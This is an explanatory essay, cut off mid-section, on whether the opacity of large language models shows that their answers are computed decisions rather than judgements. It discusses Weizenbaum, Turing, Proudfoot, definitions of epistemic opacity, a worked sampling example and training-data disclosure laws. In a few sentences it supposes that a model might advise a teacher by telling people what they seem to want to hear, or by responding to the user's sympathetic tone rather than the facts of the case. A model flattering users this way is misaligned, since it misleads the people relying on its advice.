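# Does the opacity of large language models show that they compute decisions and do not judge?

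## What is meant by calling a chatbot's answer a computed decision and not a judgement?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made such programs familiar. People ask them questions of fact, and also questions that no rule or reference book settles, such as whether a teacher should accept a late essay. Someone who answers questions like that well has good judgement. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an LLM's answer can be called a judgement too, and part of the disagreement concerns how little anyone can see of where the answer came from. Developers disclose little about the text they train on, and even the people who built the system find it hard to follow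 the steps from question to answer.

In his essay *Judging Computation* (2024), the digital humanities scholar David M. Berry writes that ChatGPT's chain of reasoning is often opaque, partly because the data is hidden and partly because the processing is difficult to follow. He says it is still clear that the system does not exercise judgement as we think of it in humans. He calls its output "a computed decision", the result of logical functions running in digital code.

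By writing "even with", Berry treats opacity as something that might have left the question in doubt, and says that it does not. He infers that the answer is computed from what computers are, not from the opacity. Whatever the details inside ChatGPT, he says, they are all logical functions. He gives no argument in that passage for the further claim that a cascade of logical functions cannot amount to judging.

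Other writers' arguments rely partly on opacity. In a 1972 passage quoted in Berry's earlier article *The Limits of Computation* (2023), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that when nobody is responsible for a machine's output, there is "no basis on which one can challenge" it. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn’t do*, Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of law cases and psychotherapy, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible. The slide's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know the reason for a particular move. Both passages are strictly about which decisions a computer should be allowed to make. Neither includes the claim that opacity stops an answer from being a judgement, though it is a short step to that claim.

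Opacity has been used as a reason not to apply mental words to machines, but it has also led people to apply them too freely. In a 1962 article, Weizenbaum quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that an activity will seem somehow intelligent to an observer who cannot understand its results.

### Weizenbaum's contrast between judgement and calculation

Berry takes his contrast from Weizenbaum, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in 1966 published ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by scanning the user's sentence for keywords and turning it into a reply by fixed rules. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so a complaint about everybody could draw the response "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum explained the trick in print, but people still confided in the program. His alarm at this contributed to his book *Computer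 Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

In Weizenbaum's book, calculation means reaching a result by rules that leave nothing open. *Computers can only play games*, a newsletter essay on the first three chapters, retells his illustration. It uses a roll of toilet paper marked off in squares, some black and white stones, and a die. A marker stone sits above a white stone, a black stone or an empty square, and the die shows one of six faces, which makes 3 × 6 = 18 possible states. For each state, a rule fixes which way to move the marker and which face of the die to turn up next. Following the rules to the end merges two groups of white stones into one, which adds two numbers. The person following them makes no choices and does not need to know what a number is.

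Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of Weizenbaum's book, explains that for him deciding is a computational activity that a programmer could eventually write down, while choice is the product of judgement and can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between calculating to make a binary decision and judging to make a moral choice. It adds that Weizenbaum was willing to accept that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself, and even to think of it as "a kind of animal". He still did not want it to make people's choices for them.

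Berry's essay relies heavily on one sentence from page 44 of Weizenbaum's book, which he introduces as a description of computers. "Judgment", Weizenbaum writes there, is not the proper word, because "their decision" would come from the application of logic only, "a logical process which could have only one outcome". The sentence is probably about the judges at a chess tournament. This part of the book deals with games, and it argues that the rules of a good game cover every situation players can meet. *Computers can only play games* reports the argument that an appeal to a tournament judge should therefore involve no judgement, because the only question is whether the move was legal, and the rules settle that. The phrase "their decision" fits those judges well, and so does the play on the word "judgment".

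If that is right, the remark has a different implication from the one Berry draws. Weizenbaum denies that tournament judges, who are human, really judge, and his reason is the task they are given, regardless of what they are made of. In the same book he quotes the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on the makers of government policy, who prided themselves on being rational and who "did not judge; they calculated". People as well as machines can therefore reach a result by calculating, and the page 44 remark alone does not settle what a machine is doing when it meets a question that no complete set of rules covers.

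Berry's reading has support in Weizenbaum's wider view of computers. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum (1975) described abstract machines, which exist only as ideas and need not obey the laws of nature, so a designer can specify one whose signals travel faster than light. On this view, a computer running a program is as detached from the world as a game of chess, and everything it does is a larger version of the stones and the die. Yet Weizenbaum also wrote, on page 227 of the 1976 book, that "computers can make psychiatric judgments" and judicial decisions too. There he accepted the word "judgments" for what computers do and objected on moral grounds to giving them such tasks, because they would reach even correct decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

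These passages leave two notions to distinguish. Judgement is reaching a verdict by weighing the relevant considerations in a case that no fixed rule settles. Some philosophers also require that the judge be committed to the verdict and answer for it. A computed decision is an output that formal operations on an input either determine or give a fixed probability. Suppose a course handbook says that the department refuses all work after noon on Friday, without exception. An administrator who turns an essay away on Saturday is only applying a rule, like the chess judge. If the handbook instead allows late work "for good cause", someone has to consider whether a parent's illness is cause enough, how late the essay is, and what would be fair to the students who submitted on time. The definitions do not rule out an output being both a computed decision and a judgement, and whether one can be both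 is a substantive question.

### How a model answers a question about a late essay

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether to accept an essay that came in two days late. The teacher explains that the student's father was in hospital and that the rules allow late work for good cause.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. Each token number corresponds to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the program multiplies and adds them using weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one user's question to the next. Part of each layer adds information from the vectors at earlier positions to the vector at a given position. By the upper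 layers, the vector for "it" at the end of the question can carry information from "essay", "late" and "hospital".

At the top of the stack the program computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for the next piece of text. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. Take some invented scores, and pretend that only three tokens are in the running: "Yes" with 2, "It" with 1 and "No" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities come to about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5 the gaps widen, to about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

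The program then samples a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.30 falls in the stretch assigned to "Yes", and a draw of 0.70 falls in the stretch assigned to "It". The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. If the chosen token is "It", the next will very likely be "depends". The program repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Because the draws are random, two teachers who ask the same question can get differently worded answers, and sometimes different advice. Many current models also generate a long passage of working in the same way before the answer that the user sees.

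Everything particular to the model is in its weights, which come from training in several stages. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe the basic stage in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. The algorithm receives a sequence of words, predicts the next token, and changes its weights according to the difference between its prediction and the actual next token. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If that probability was 2%, the error is about 3.9; if training raises it to 20%, the error falls to about 1.6. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a program that continues text plausibly. Asked about the late essay, it might continue with four more questions from an imaginary teachers' forum, because that is also a plausible continuation.

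Developers therefore train the model further. They typically show it examples of good replies and adjust the weights to make replies of that kind more probable. Then they let it produce answers, have people or other programs score them, and adjust the weights again to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the graders like answers that include a question about the course rules and mention fairness to other students, the model will tend to produce such answers. Some developers describe the aim as good judgement, as Anthropic does in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. Heersmink and colleagues, writing about the chatbots of 2023, call the algorithm "a statistical prediction engine". That description fits the basic stage of training better than the finished product. After the later stages, the 66.5% for "Yes" is no longer an estimate of how a web text would continue, because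 the graders' preferences have changed it.

A chatbot's answer meets the definition of a computed decision. The weights, the question, the temperature and the random numbers together determine the answer. Without the random numbers, the other inputs determine the probability of each possible answer. Weizenbaum's phrase about a process with only one outcome does not quite fit a program that samples, but he would hardly have thought the difference important. He wrote that computers can flip coins in much more sophisticated ways than people can, and choosing at random is no closer to judgement than doing arithmetic is.

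The example also shows why the process is hard to follow. Whoever runs the model can record every multiplication, but no single line of that record shows why "Yes" got a score of 2. The reason may have been the hospital, the phrase "good cause", or a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

### What opacity is, and whose

The usual starting point is a definition of epistemic opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in a 2009 article on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, some element of the process that is relevant to knowledge. Müller (2025) quotes and builds on this definition in *Deep opacity in AI*.

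Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, so a refrigerator may be opaque to its owner and clear to a repairer. When a reader objected that he did not know how his own refrigerator worked, Schliesser (2026) replied in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that the relevant person is the responsible agent. In his version, a process is opaque if that agent cannot survey its steps in time to act on them. For current LLMs, he writes, neither users nor engineers can do so while the model is running, and it is far from obvious that they always could afterwards. Under the definition, one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. Many ordinary processes are therefore opaque to nearly everyone, which is a reason not to draw large conclusions from the word "opaque" alone.

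Juan Durán and Nico Formanek changed the definition in 2018. In their version, which Müller also quotes, X cannot access or survey the steps of the *justification*. The two versions can give different results for the late essay. If an engineer has the full record of multiplications, the process is arguably less opaque to her on Humphreys's version, depending on which elements count as relevant. On Durán and Formanek's version, the record helps only if she can find in it the reasons for accepting the essay. Müller prefers their focus on justification. When a bank tells an applicant only that the system has rejected a credit card application, and the applicant asks why, they want to know what justified the refusal, not just what caused it.

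Müller does not discuss a difficulty here. We can lack access to the steps of a justification only if those steps exist. If the model's "Yes" came from nothing that could count as a reason, an observer who finds no reasons has missed nothing. From outside, the observer cannot tell whether the justification is hidden or missing.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three causes of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies and states, which publication would address. The second is that most people lack the technical training to read code, which education would address. The third is that machine learning at a useful scale works in ways that do not match how humans reason, so even a trained reader with full access may not understand it. Neither publication nor education would be enough to solve this third problem.

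Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. With shallow opacity, the person affected does not know them, but the institution could find them out if it wanted to. With standard opacity, the familiar "black box", the experts do not know them either. With deep opacity, the experts could not know them however hard they tried. His chapter is not quite consistent about the line between standard and deep opacity. He says that standard opacity concerns what experts can know "even after research", but a page later he allows that an analyst may be able to overcome it. His case for deep opacity is clearer. Nobody can say what a dataset will reveal about a person once someone combines it with other data or applies a method not yet invented. This is a point about privacy, and it does not show that investigators can never understand how a language model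 works.

The most useful way to divide the opacity of LLMs is by what is unknown. Heersmink and colleagues distinguish data transparency from algorithmic transparency, and say that for most users current models largely lack both. Data opacity is not knowing what a model learned from. Process opacity is not knowing why its internal operations led to this output, even when every operation can be recorded. A company could end much of the data opacity by publishing its training text, but the score for "Yes" would be no easier to explain. An investigator might also trace that score to the word "hospital" without seeing any of the training text.

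Commercial products are opaque for another reason. Jonathan, an operations researcher who commented on Schliesser's post, points out that companies tune their models to unpublished measures and wrap them in software that alters their inputs and outputs, so the results can change without warning. The teacher who asks again next month may be using a different system with the same name.

### Three claims about opacity and judgement

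People who say that an LLM merely computes *because* nobody can see how it reaches its answers may mean any of three things. The constitutive claim is that opacity makes the answer a computed one:

1. Nobody can follow how the model got from the question about the essay to its answer.
2. An answer is computed, and not judged, if nobody can follow how it came about.
3. So the model's answer is computed and not judged.

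Calling a chatbot's answer a computed decision and not a judgement is a claim about what the answer is. If the model's opacity were what kept the answer from being a judgement, a complete explanation of the model could remove that obstacle without changing its weights.

The evidential claim is more modest, and concerns what anyone is entitled to say:

1. To be entitled to call an answer a judgement, one needs grounds for thinking that it came from weighing what bears on the case.
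2. Opacity takes those grounds away, because a model could produce the same words by weighing the hospital visit against the rule or by repeating what people usually write about late essays.
3. So no one is entitled to call the answer a judgement.

On this reading, the answer may still be a judgement. The conclusion is only that nobody has grounds to call it one, and better evidence could settle the matter either way. Much depends on whether premise 2 is right that opacity removes all such grounds, since the model's behaviour across many cases is also evidence.

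The accountability claim concerns what other people can do with the answer:

1. A judgement must have a basis that others can examine and challenge.
2. Nobody can examine the basis of an opaque answer.
3. So an opaque answer lacks something that a judgement must have.

This is the closest of the three to Weizenbaum's complaint of 1972 and to the rejected applicant's. Under it, an answer could come from weighing and still not count as a judgement, because nobody can inspect the weighing. It also raises the question of who has to supply the basis. Müller wants the humans who rely on an AI system to be able to explain their own decisions. In the case of the essay, that would be the teacher, who can be asked for reasons whatever went on inside the model. Müller does not expect the system to explain its reasoning, which he thinks would take far more moral autonomy than people now attribute to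 such systems.

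## Can ignorance of how an answer was produced make it a computed one?

Suppose a company runs two copies of a language model with identical weights. For the first copy, it publishes the training text, a record of every operation behind each answer, and a full explanation of why those operations led to that answer. It seals the second copy, and nobody who uses or maintains that copy knows the first exists. A teacher asks both copies the question about the late essay in the same words. To rule out chance, the company gives both copies the same temperature and random numbers. Both advise the teacher to accept the essay, because a parent's stay in hospital is good cause. The two copies perform the same multiplications in the same order to produce their answers.

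The sealed copy and the published copy did the same thing, and they differ only in what people have had the chance to read. Yet the constitutive claim implies that the sealed copy's answer is merely computed, because nobody can follow how it came about, while the published copy's answer could still be a judgement.

The claim also oddly implies that if the company unseals the second copy on Friday, Monday's advice stops being merely computed, four days after the teacher acted on it. Opacity also depends on the person, since an engineer may be able to follow a process that the teacher cannot. A defender of the claim could say that the answer is computed for the teacher and perhaps judged for the engineer. That avoids a contradiction, but "computed" and "judged" then describe what the teacher and the engineer know, not what the answer is.

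A better defence would define opacity by what anyone could ever find out. Müller's deep opacity is of this kind, since experts could not overcome it however hard they tried. The example of identical copies does not refute this version, because the copies are equally explainable in principle. But being beyond explanation seems to have little to do with being a computation. The clearest computations, like Weizenbaum's stones and die, are ones that people can follow completely.

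In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer around 1950. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. The program was therefore opaque to everyone who saw only its replies, but not to Turing. Its replies were computations whether or not the person reading them knew how the program worked. Turing himself used the example to show that people can fail to find the laws behind some behaviour even when such laws exist.

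The argument from the two copies still has a gap, because things can be alike inside and yet differ in kind. A perfect forgery of a banknote matches the real one fibre for fibre but is not money, because of who printed it. The argument works only if whether a verdict is a judgement depends on how it was produced, and not on how other people regard it. That condition holds if judging means weighing what bears on a case. But someone could reject this definition and hold that observers help to make an answer a judgement. Turing provides the best support for that view.

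### Turing on what people can explain

Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He says there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. We have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it hardly seems to follow a plan. So one person may consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

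Turing then proposed an experiment with a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions using pencil and paper. A weak chess player sits in one room. A second weak player and an operator with a paper machine for chess sit in another. The first player exchanges moves with one of them and tries to tell which it is. Turing thought this might be quite difficult, and mentioned that he had done a rougher version of the experiment. He reported neither the number of games nor an error rate, so the experiment shows at most that a player can confuse the two.

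Turing thought that being unable to explain or predict behaviour tempts us to see intelligence in it only when the behaviour also seems to follow a plan. Nobody can predict the crackle on a badly tuned radio, but nobody thinks it intelligent, because it seems to have no purpose. A chatbot's advice about an essay does seem to have a purpose, so our ignorance of how it was produced can tempt us to credit the chatbot with intelligence.

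Turing returned to the subject in 1950. He observed that when someone describes how a machine could do a supposedly human thing, people think the method "really rather base". He compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. We find an operation of the mind that we can explain mechanically, say it is not the real mind, strip it off and look underneath. We may eventually reach the real mind, or a last skin with nothing in it. Turing admitted that this argument was not convincing. But he expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, so he clearly did not count opacity against a machine.

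Turing's most quoted remark on the subject comes from a 1952 BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing said that as soon as one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. One might then be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". Jefferson took him to mean that nobody knows the wiring in people, but Turing said he did not mean that. Engineers knew the wiring of their machine, and it still sometimes did something weird that they had not expected. They could have predicted it in principle, but this was usually too much trouble. The engineer who has a record of every multiplication but cannot say why "Yes" scored highest is in much the same position.

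### Proudfoot's reading

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was proposing something more unusual than the behaviourism most commentators attribute to him, on which a machine that behaves intelligently enough is intelligent. In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014), she argues that an emotional concept is what philosophers now call a response-dependent one. Colour and beauty are the usual examples. On this kind of theory, a thing is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, so its colour does not depend on each person's whim. A physicist's account of the light coming off a tomato therefore leaves out part of what it is to be red.

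Applied to intelligence, the theory would be that something is intelligent if and only if it appears so to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot finds Turing's version of those conditions in his imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to work out which is the computer. The computer does well if it fools interrogators as often as a man does in a similar game where he pretends to be a woman. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) sets out the criterion that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no limits on the questions. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines that are only logically possible, such as one that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table.

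Her reading explains the game's strange design. Turing hid the machine, told it to deceive, and counted the interrogator's mistakes. If he had wanted to measure only what the machine could do, he could have given it a list of problems. The reading also explains why he thought he could replace the question of whether machines can think with one about how well they do in the game.

Proudfoot reports that Peter Millican, another philosopher, reads "emotional" as Turing's warning to guard against the prejudice that affects our judgements of intelligence. She replies that Turing used a different phrase, "purely emotional", for irrational objections to machine intelligence, and that the 1948 section does not mention bias. But Turing's wording gives Millican some support, since people usually speak of a temptation to imagine something when it may not be there.

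Bernardo Gonçalves, a historian of the Turing test, first objected that a criterion based on how a machine strikes people gives engineers a reason to build machines that merely deceive. Proudfoot answers that nothing in the criterion implies that tricks would work best. The interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side, so any habit of treating things as human should affect both equally over enough trials. More recently, Gonçalves has read the 1948 passage as evidence that Turing knew ordinary people are easily fooled into seeing intelligence, while experts make the opposite error of explaining it away (*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025). On that reading, observers' responses are a source of mistakes and not part of what intelligence is.

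In *Deceptive Appearances*, Wheeler (2020) agrees with Proudfoot that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but favours what he calls a reference-fixing model. Roughly, people's responses pick out which property a word stands for, but don't settle what that property is. People first picked out water by its look and taste, and it turned out to be H₂O. Intelligence could likewise turn out to be something inside the machine, in which case two identical copies would both have it or both lack it.

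Even if Proudfoot is right about what Turing meant, and Turing was right about intelligence, that does not support the constitutive claim. In her criterion, the observer is an interrogator who is not an expert on machines and sees only typed replies. Publishing one copy's records therefore does not change how either copy does in the test, and if one passes, so does the other. The reaction of an engineer who has read the records and is no longer impressed does not count, just as a tomato is still red when it looks different under a blue lamp.

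The criterion is also only a sufficient condition for thinking. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the game. So if a machine fails to impress observers, that does not show that it merely computes.

An observer's response to a machine counts only under certain conditions, and one of them is that the observer doesn't know how the machine works. Ignorance can therefore help a machine qualify as thinking, which is the most awkward point for the constitutive claim. In a chapter on free will, Proudfoot finds the same pattern in Turing's remarks about learning machines that surprise their teachers, and credits him with the view that free will also depends on how we respond to an agent. Gonçalves notes that language models can now pass the Turing test. If the tests they pass meet Proudfoot's conditions, they count as thinking by her criterion, however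 little anyone knows about how they work.

Proudfoot went further in an earlier paper, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, where she wrote that if intelligence is an emotional concept, no observer-independent fact makes a thing intelligent. If the same held for judgement, the evidential claim would fail along with the constitutive one, because there would be no observer-independent fact to lack evidence for. By 2014 she was stressing that the object's properties matter too, and that Turing's remarks suggest that intelligence is real. Her later view is easier to accept, because whether the chatbot took the hospital visit into account does not seem to depend on who is watching.

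### How not knowing can make a program look cleverer

In *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, Weizenbaum (1962) reports Minsky's remark that people see intelligence in what they cannot understand. He adds that an observer who begins to understand what has been going on often feels "fooled a little", and then declares the behaviour "merely mechanical" or "algorithmic". Minsky later held a similar view of intelligence itself. According to Jack Copeland, the editor of Turing's papers, Minsky compared it to the "unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as we discover them.

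Weizenbaum's article described a program that played five-in-a-row and seemed cleverer than it was. In a passage that Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum proposed measuring the success of such programs by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the length of time they stayed fooled. Suppose a program fools 80% of its observers for ten minutes, which gives a score of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If its author then publishes the strategy, and the program fools only 20% of new observers, for two minutes, the score falls to 0.4, though the program makes the same moves as before. The sealed copy of the language model would probably score higher than the other copy on this measure. But the measure is about the audience and was never meant to show how intelligent a program is. Weizenbaum took care to explain that his own program had very little intelligence.

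Joseph Weizenbaum made the point again in his 1966 paper *ELIZA*, which begins with the saying that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that once a program's workings are explained in plain language, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

Opacity can therefore lead people to deny judgement, or to see it where there is none. The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect. Gonçalves pairs it with the AI effect, in which people think a task needs intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then decide that it never did. People can react this way without being told how the machine works. Proudfoot quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who told the *New York Times* in 1996, after Deep Blue had played Kasparov, that he used to think chess required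 thought and now realised that it didn't.

This evidence comes from the observations of people who built or studied programs, and none of them measured the effect by explaining a program to one group and not to another. ELIZA fits the pattern badly, because people kept confiding in it after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. The observations are enough to show that a person's impression is a poor guide in either direction. The teacher who gets thoughtful advice from the sealed copy may be too quick to believe that it considered the family's situation, and an engineer who has spent the afternoon looking at multiplications may be too quick to deny it.

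### An objection that no trace could answer

Suppose a critic says that the sealed copy's advice is not a judgement, because nobody can find any weighing in that copy. The teacher then shows the critic the published copy, with records showing that the word "hospital" raised the score for accepting the essay, that the two days' delay lowered it, and that the phrase "good cause" strengthened the effect of "hospital". The critic replies that this is only arithmetic, so the published copy did not judge either.

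The critic has now rejected the untraced answer for lack of evidence and the traced one for being visibly mechanical. Since the verdict is the same either way, it depends on the premise that no mechanical process can be judgement, not on opacity. This premise is close to Berry's reason for calling ChatGPT's output a computed decision. It may be true, but the critic would have to defend it directly, and it would apply equally to a model that everyone understood.

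Turing anticipated this move in 1952. He told the others that if he gave a longer explanation of how a machine might find analogies, they would probably agree that it could do all that and still refuse to call it thinking. Newman replied that people are disappointed to learn that the big machines only add and multiply, but that to conclude "That's not thinking" is "rather begging the question". He said that a visitor who looks through binoculars at the pictures in the old churches of Ravenna might decide that they are only little coloured stones with cement in between. The comparison shows that a correct description of the small parts leaves open what they make up. It does not prove that a machine thinks, since many heaps of coloured stones are not pictures.

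People are sometimes right to withdraw a mental word after an explanation. Those who learned how ELIZA worked had good reason to stop thinking that it understood them. The explanation showed that a keyword, "everybody", had triggered a stock reply, regardless of who the user meant or what those people had done. A clerk following the same rules by hand would have shown no more understanding. An explanation of the chatbot could have the same effect. It might show that the model recommends accepting late essays whenever the teacher sounds sympathetic, and that the hospital made no difference. The problem would then be what the mechanism responded to, not that there was a mechanism.

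A critic can therefore escape the dilemma by saying in advance what a trace would have to show for the answer to count as a judgement. For the late essay, it might have to show that the advice depended on why the essay was late, how late it was and what was fair to other students, and not on flattery. The critic would then be making the evidential claim, that opacity matters because it keeps people from finding out whether the model met the requirement.

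### Who has to prove what

Opacity and evidence are both relative to a person, so the relativity of opacity does not weaken the evidential claim. The engineer with the published records may have grounds for calling the advice a judgement, even though the teacher with the sealed copy lacks those grounds. If the teacher then learns that the two copies have identical weights, the published records become evidence about the sealed copy too, although nobody has opened it.

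The claim is too strong if it means that opacity removes all grounds. Turing pointed out that examiners already use oral examinations to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", without looking inside the candidate's head. The teacher can likewise change the case and ask again, supposing that the father went into hospital a week after the deadline, that the handbook allows no exceptions, or that the student asked for extra time beforehand. If the advice changes when a relevant fact changes, and stays the same when only the teacher's tone does, that is some evidence of weighing. It is better evidence than one fluent answer, which the ELIZA effect should make people distrust.

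The philosopher James Moor interprets the Turing test in a similar way. According to Proudfoot, who disagrees with him, he regards success in the game as good inductive evidence of intelligence, which later failures can overturn. She objects that this does not explain what intelligence is. Her objection matters less for judgement, because we already have a definition to test against. But this kind of questioning can mislead, because a model might have learned from thousands of similar discussions which changes usually matter, and nobody can easily tell from its replies how far that differs from weighing considerations.

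The burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim. Someone who calls the chatbot's advice a judgement has to give grounds for thinking that it came from weighing the case. It is not enough that the advice sounds considered, or that nobody has shown otherwise. Someone who calls the advice a computed decision can establish that from how the program works. To add that it is not a judgement, they need either evidence that the model responded to the wrong things or an argument that computation excludes judgement. The teacher who has neither can reasonably say that she does not know whether the advice was a judgement. But if the company advertises the model's good judgement while keeping the records sealed, it is withholding the evidence that would best test its own claim.

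## What does hidden training data leave in doubt?

Suppose the members of a teachers' forum once discussed a case almost identical to that of the late essay, and most said to accept the work. If a language model was trained on that thread, its advice to the teacher may be their verdict in new words, in which case any weighing happened on the forum.

The evidential claim also applies to hidden training data. A good verdict is weak evidence of judgement if the model could have recalled it, that is, reproduced a verdict, or the gist of one, that people had already reached about the same case. For most commercial models, only the developer can check whether the training data included such a verdict.

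### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about how they build, release and monitor their main models. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from stricter criteria, since only nine of the hundred stayed the same, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's five largest public datasets as "Not disclosed".

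The most important finding here is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. A reader who sees a test score of 90% therefore can't tell how many of the questions were in the model's training data.

Two laws now require more disclosure. One is the European Union's AI Act, which obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the duty began in August 2025, the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. In January 2026 the three researchers found only five summaries, none from a major developer. There were 39 by 7 August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement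 day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab gave most of them a C for transparency. No company had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had not said which version they used.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical in this respect. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest option on the form, and names one dataset, Common Crawl. It describes the sites it crawled only by type, such as legal and government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It also lists data from people's use of products such as ChatGPT, text generated by its earlier models, and examples written by experienced professionals. A verdict about a late essay could have come from any of these. The teacher can safely assume the training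 text includes many discussions of late essays, but she can't tell whether it includes a case like hers.

California's law took effect in January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of a few short paragraphs about all its systems together and names no dataset. xAI went to court to block the law, but a federal judge refused in March, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. xAI's appeal was still undecided on 28 November, and the duty remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

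The European summaries are meant mainly to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, and a rights holder can use a list of sources. But finding out whether a model recalled a verdict requires searching the text itself.

### What open models allow

Publishing a model's weights does not make its training text available. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that little is known about which data gave R1 its skill in mathematics and coding. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none came with the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

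A few projects disclose much more. The best known is OLMo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training text and code along with the weights. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements about the basic stage of training. The 27 releases that offered little beyond weights met 5.19 requirements on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 each met 17. Islam and Zaman note that some of the gap between the two groups comes from how they sorted the models, because publishing data and code both put a model in the open group and earned it points. None of the 41 releases fully met the requirement on overlap between training data and tests.

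Outsiders can search OLMo's training data, though. In 2025 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes seconds to find passages in the training text that match parts of an OLMo model's answer word for word. If the tool found the forum thread with the same advice in the same phrases, recall would be a good explanation. If it found nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could have picked up the verdict from a paraphrase or from a thread in another language.

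Researchers with enough computing power could also delete every discussion of sick parents from OLMo's training text, retrain it and see whether its advice changed. That would test recall more directly than any search for matching words. But the result would be about OLMo, not the model the teacher asked.

### Judging a news site by its address

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compares how models and people decide whether a news site is reliable. The task suits the question because experts at two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, have already rated news sites. The details below come from the preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025).

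The researchers started from 7,715 English-language sites and kept the 2,286 whose homepages they could download and all six models could classify. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Each model received the text of a homepage and had to classify the site as reliable or unreliable and list keywords that justified the answer. The researchers did not define "reliable" or "unreliable" for the models.

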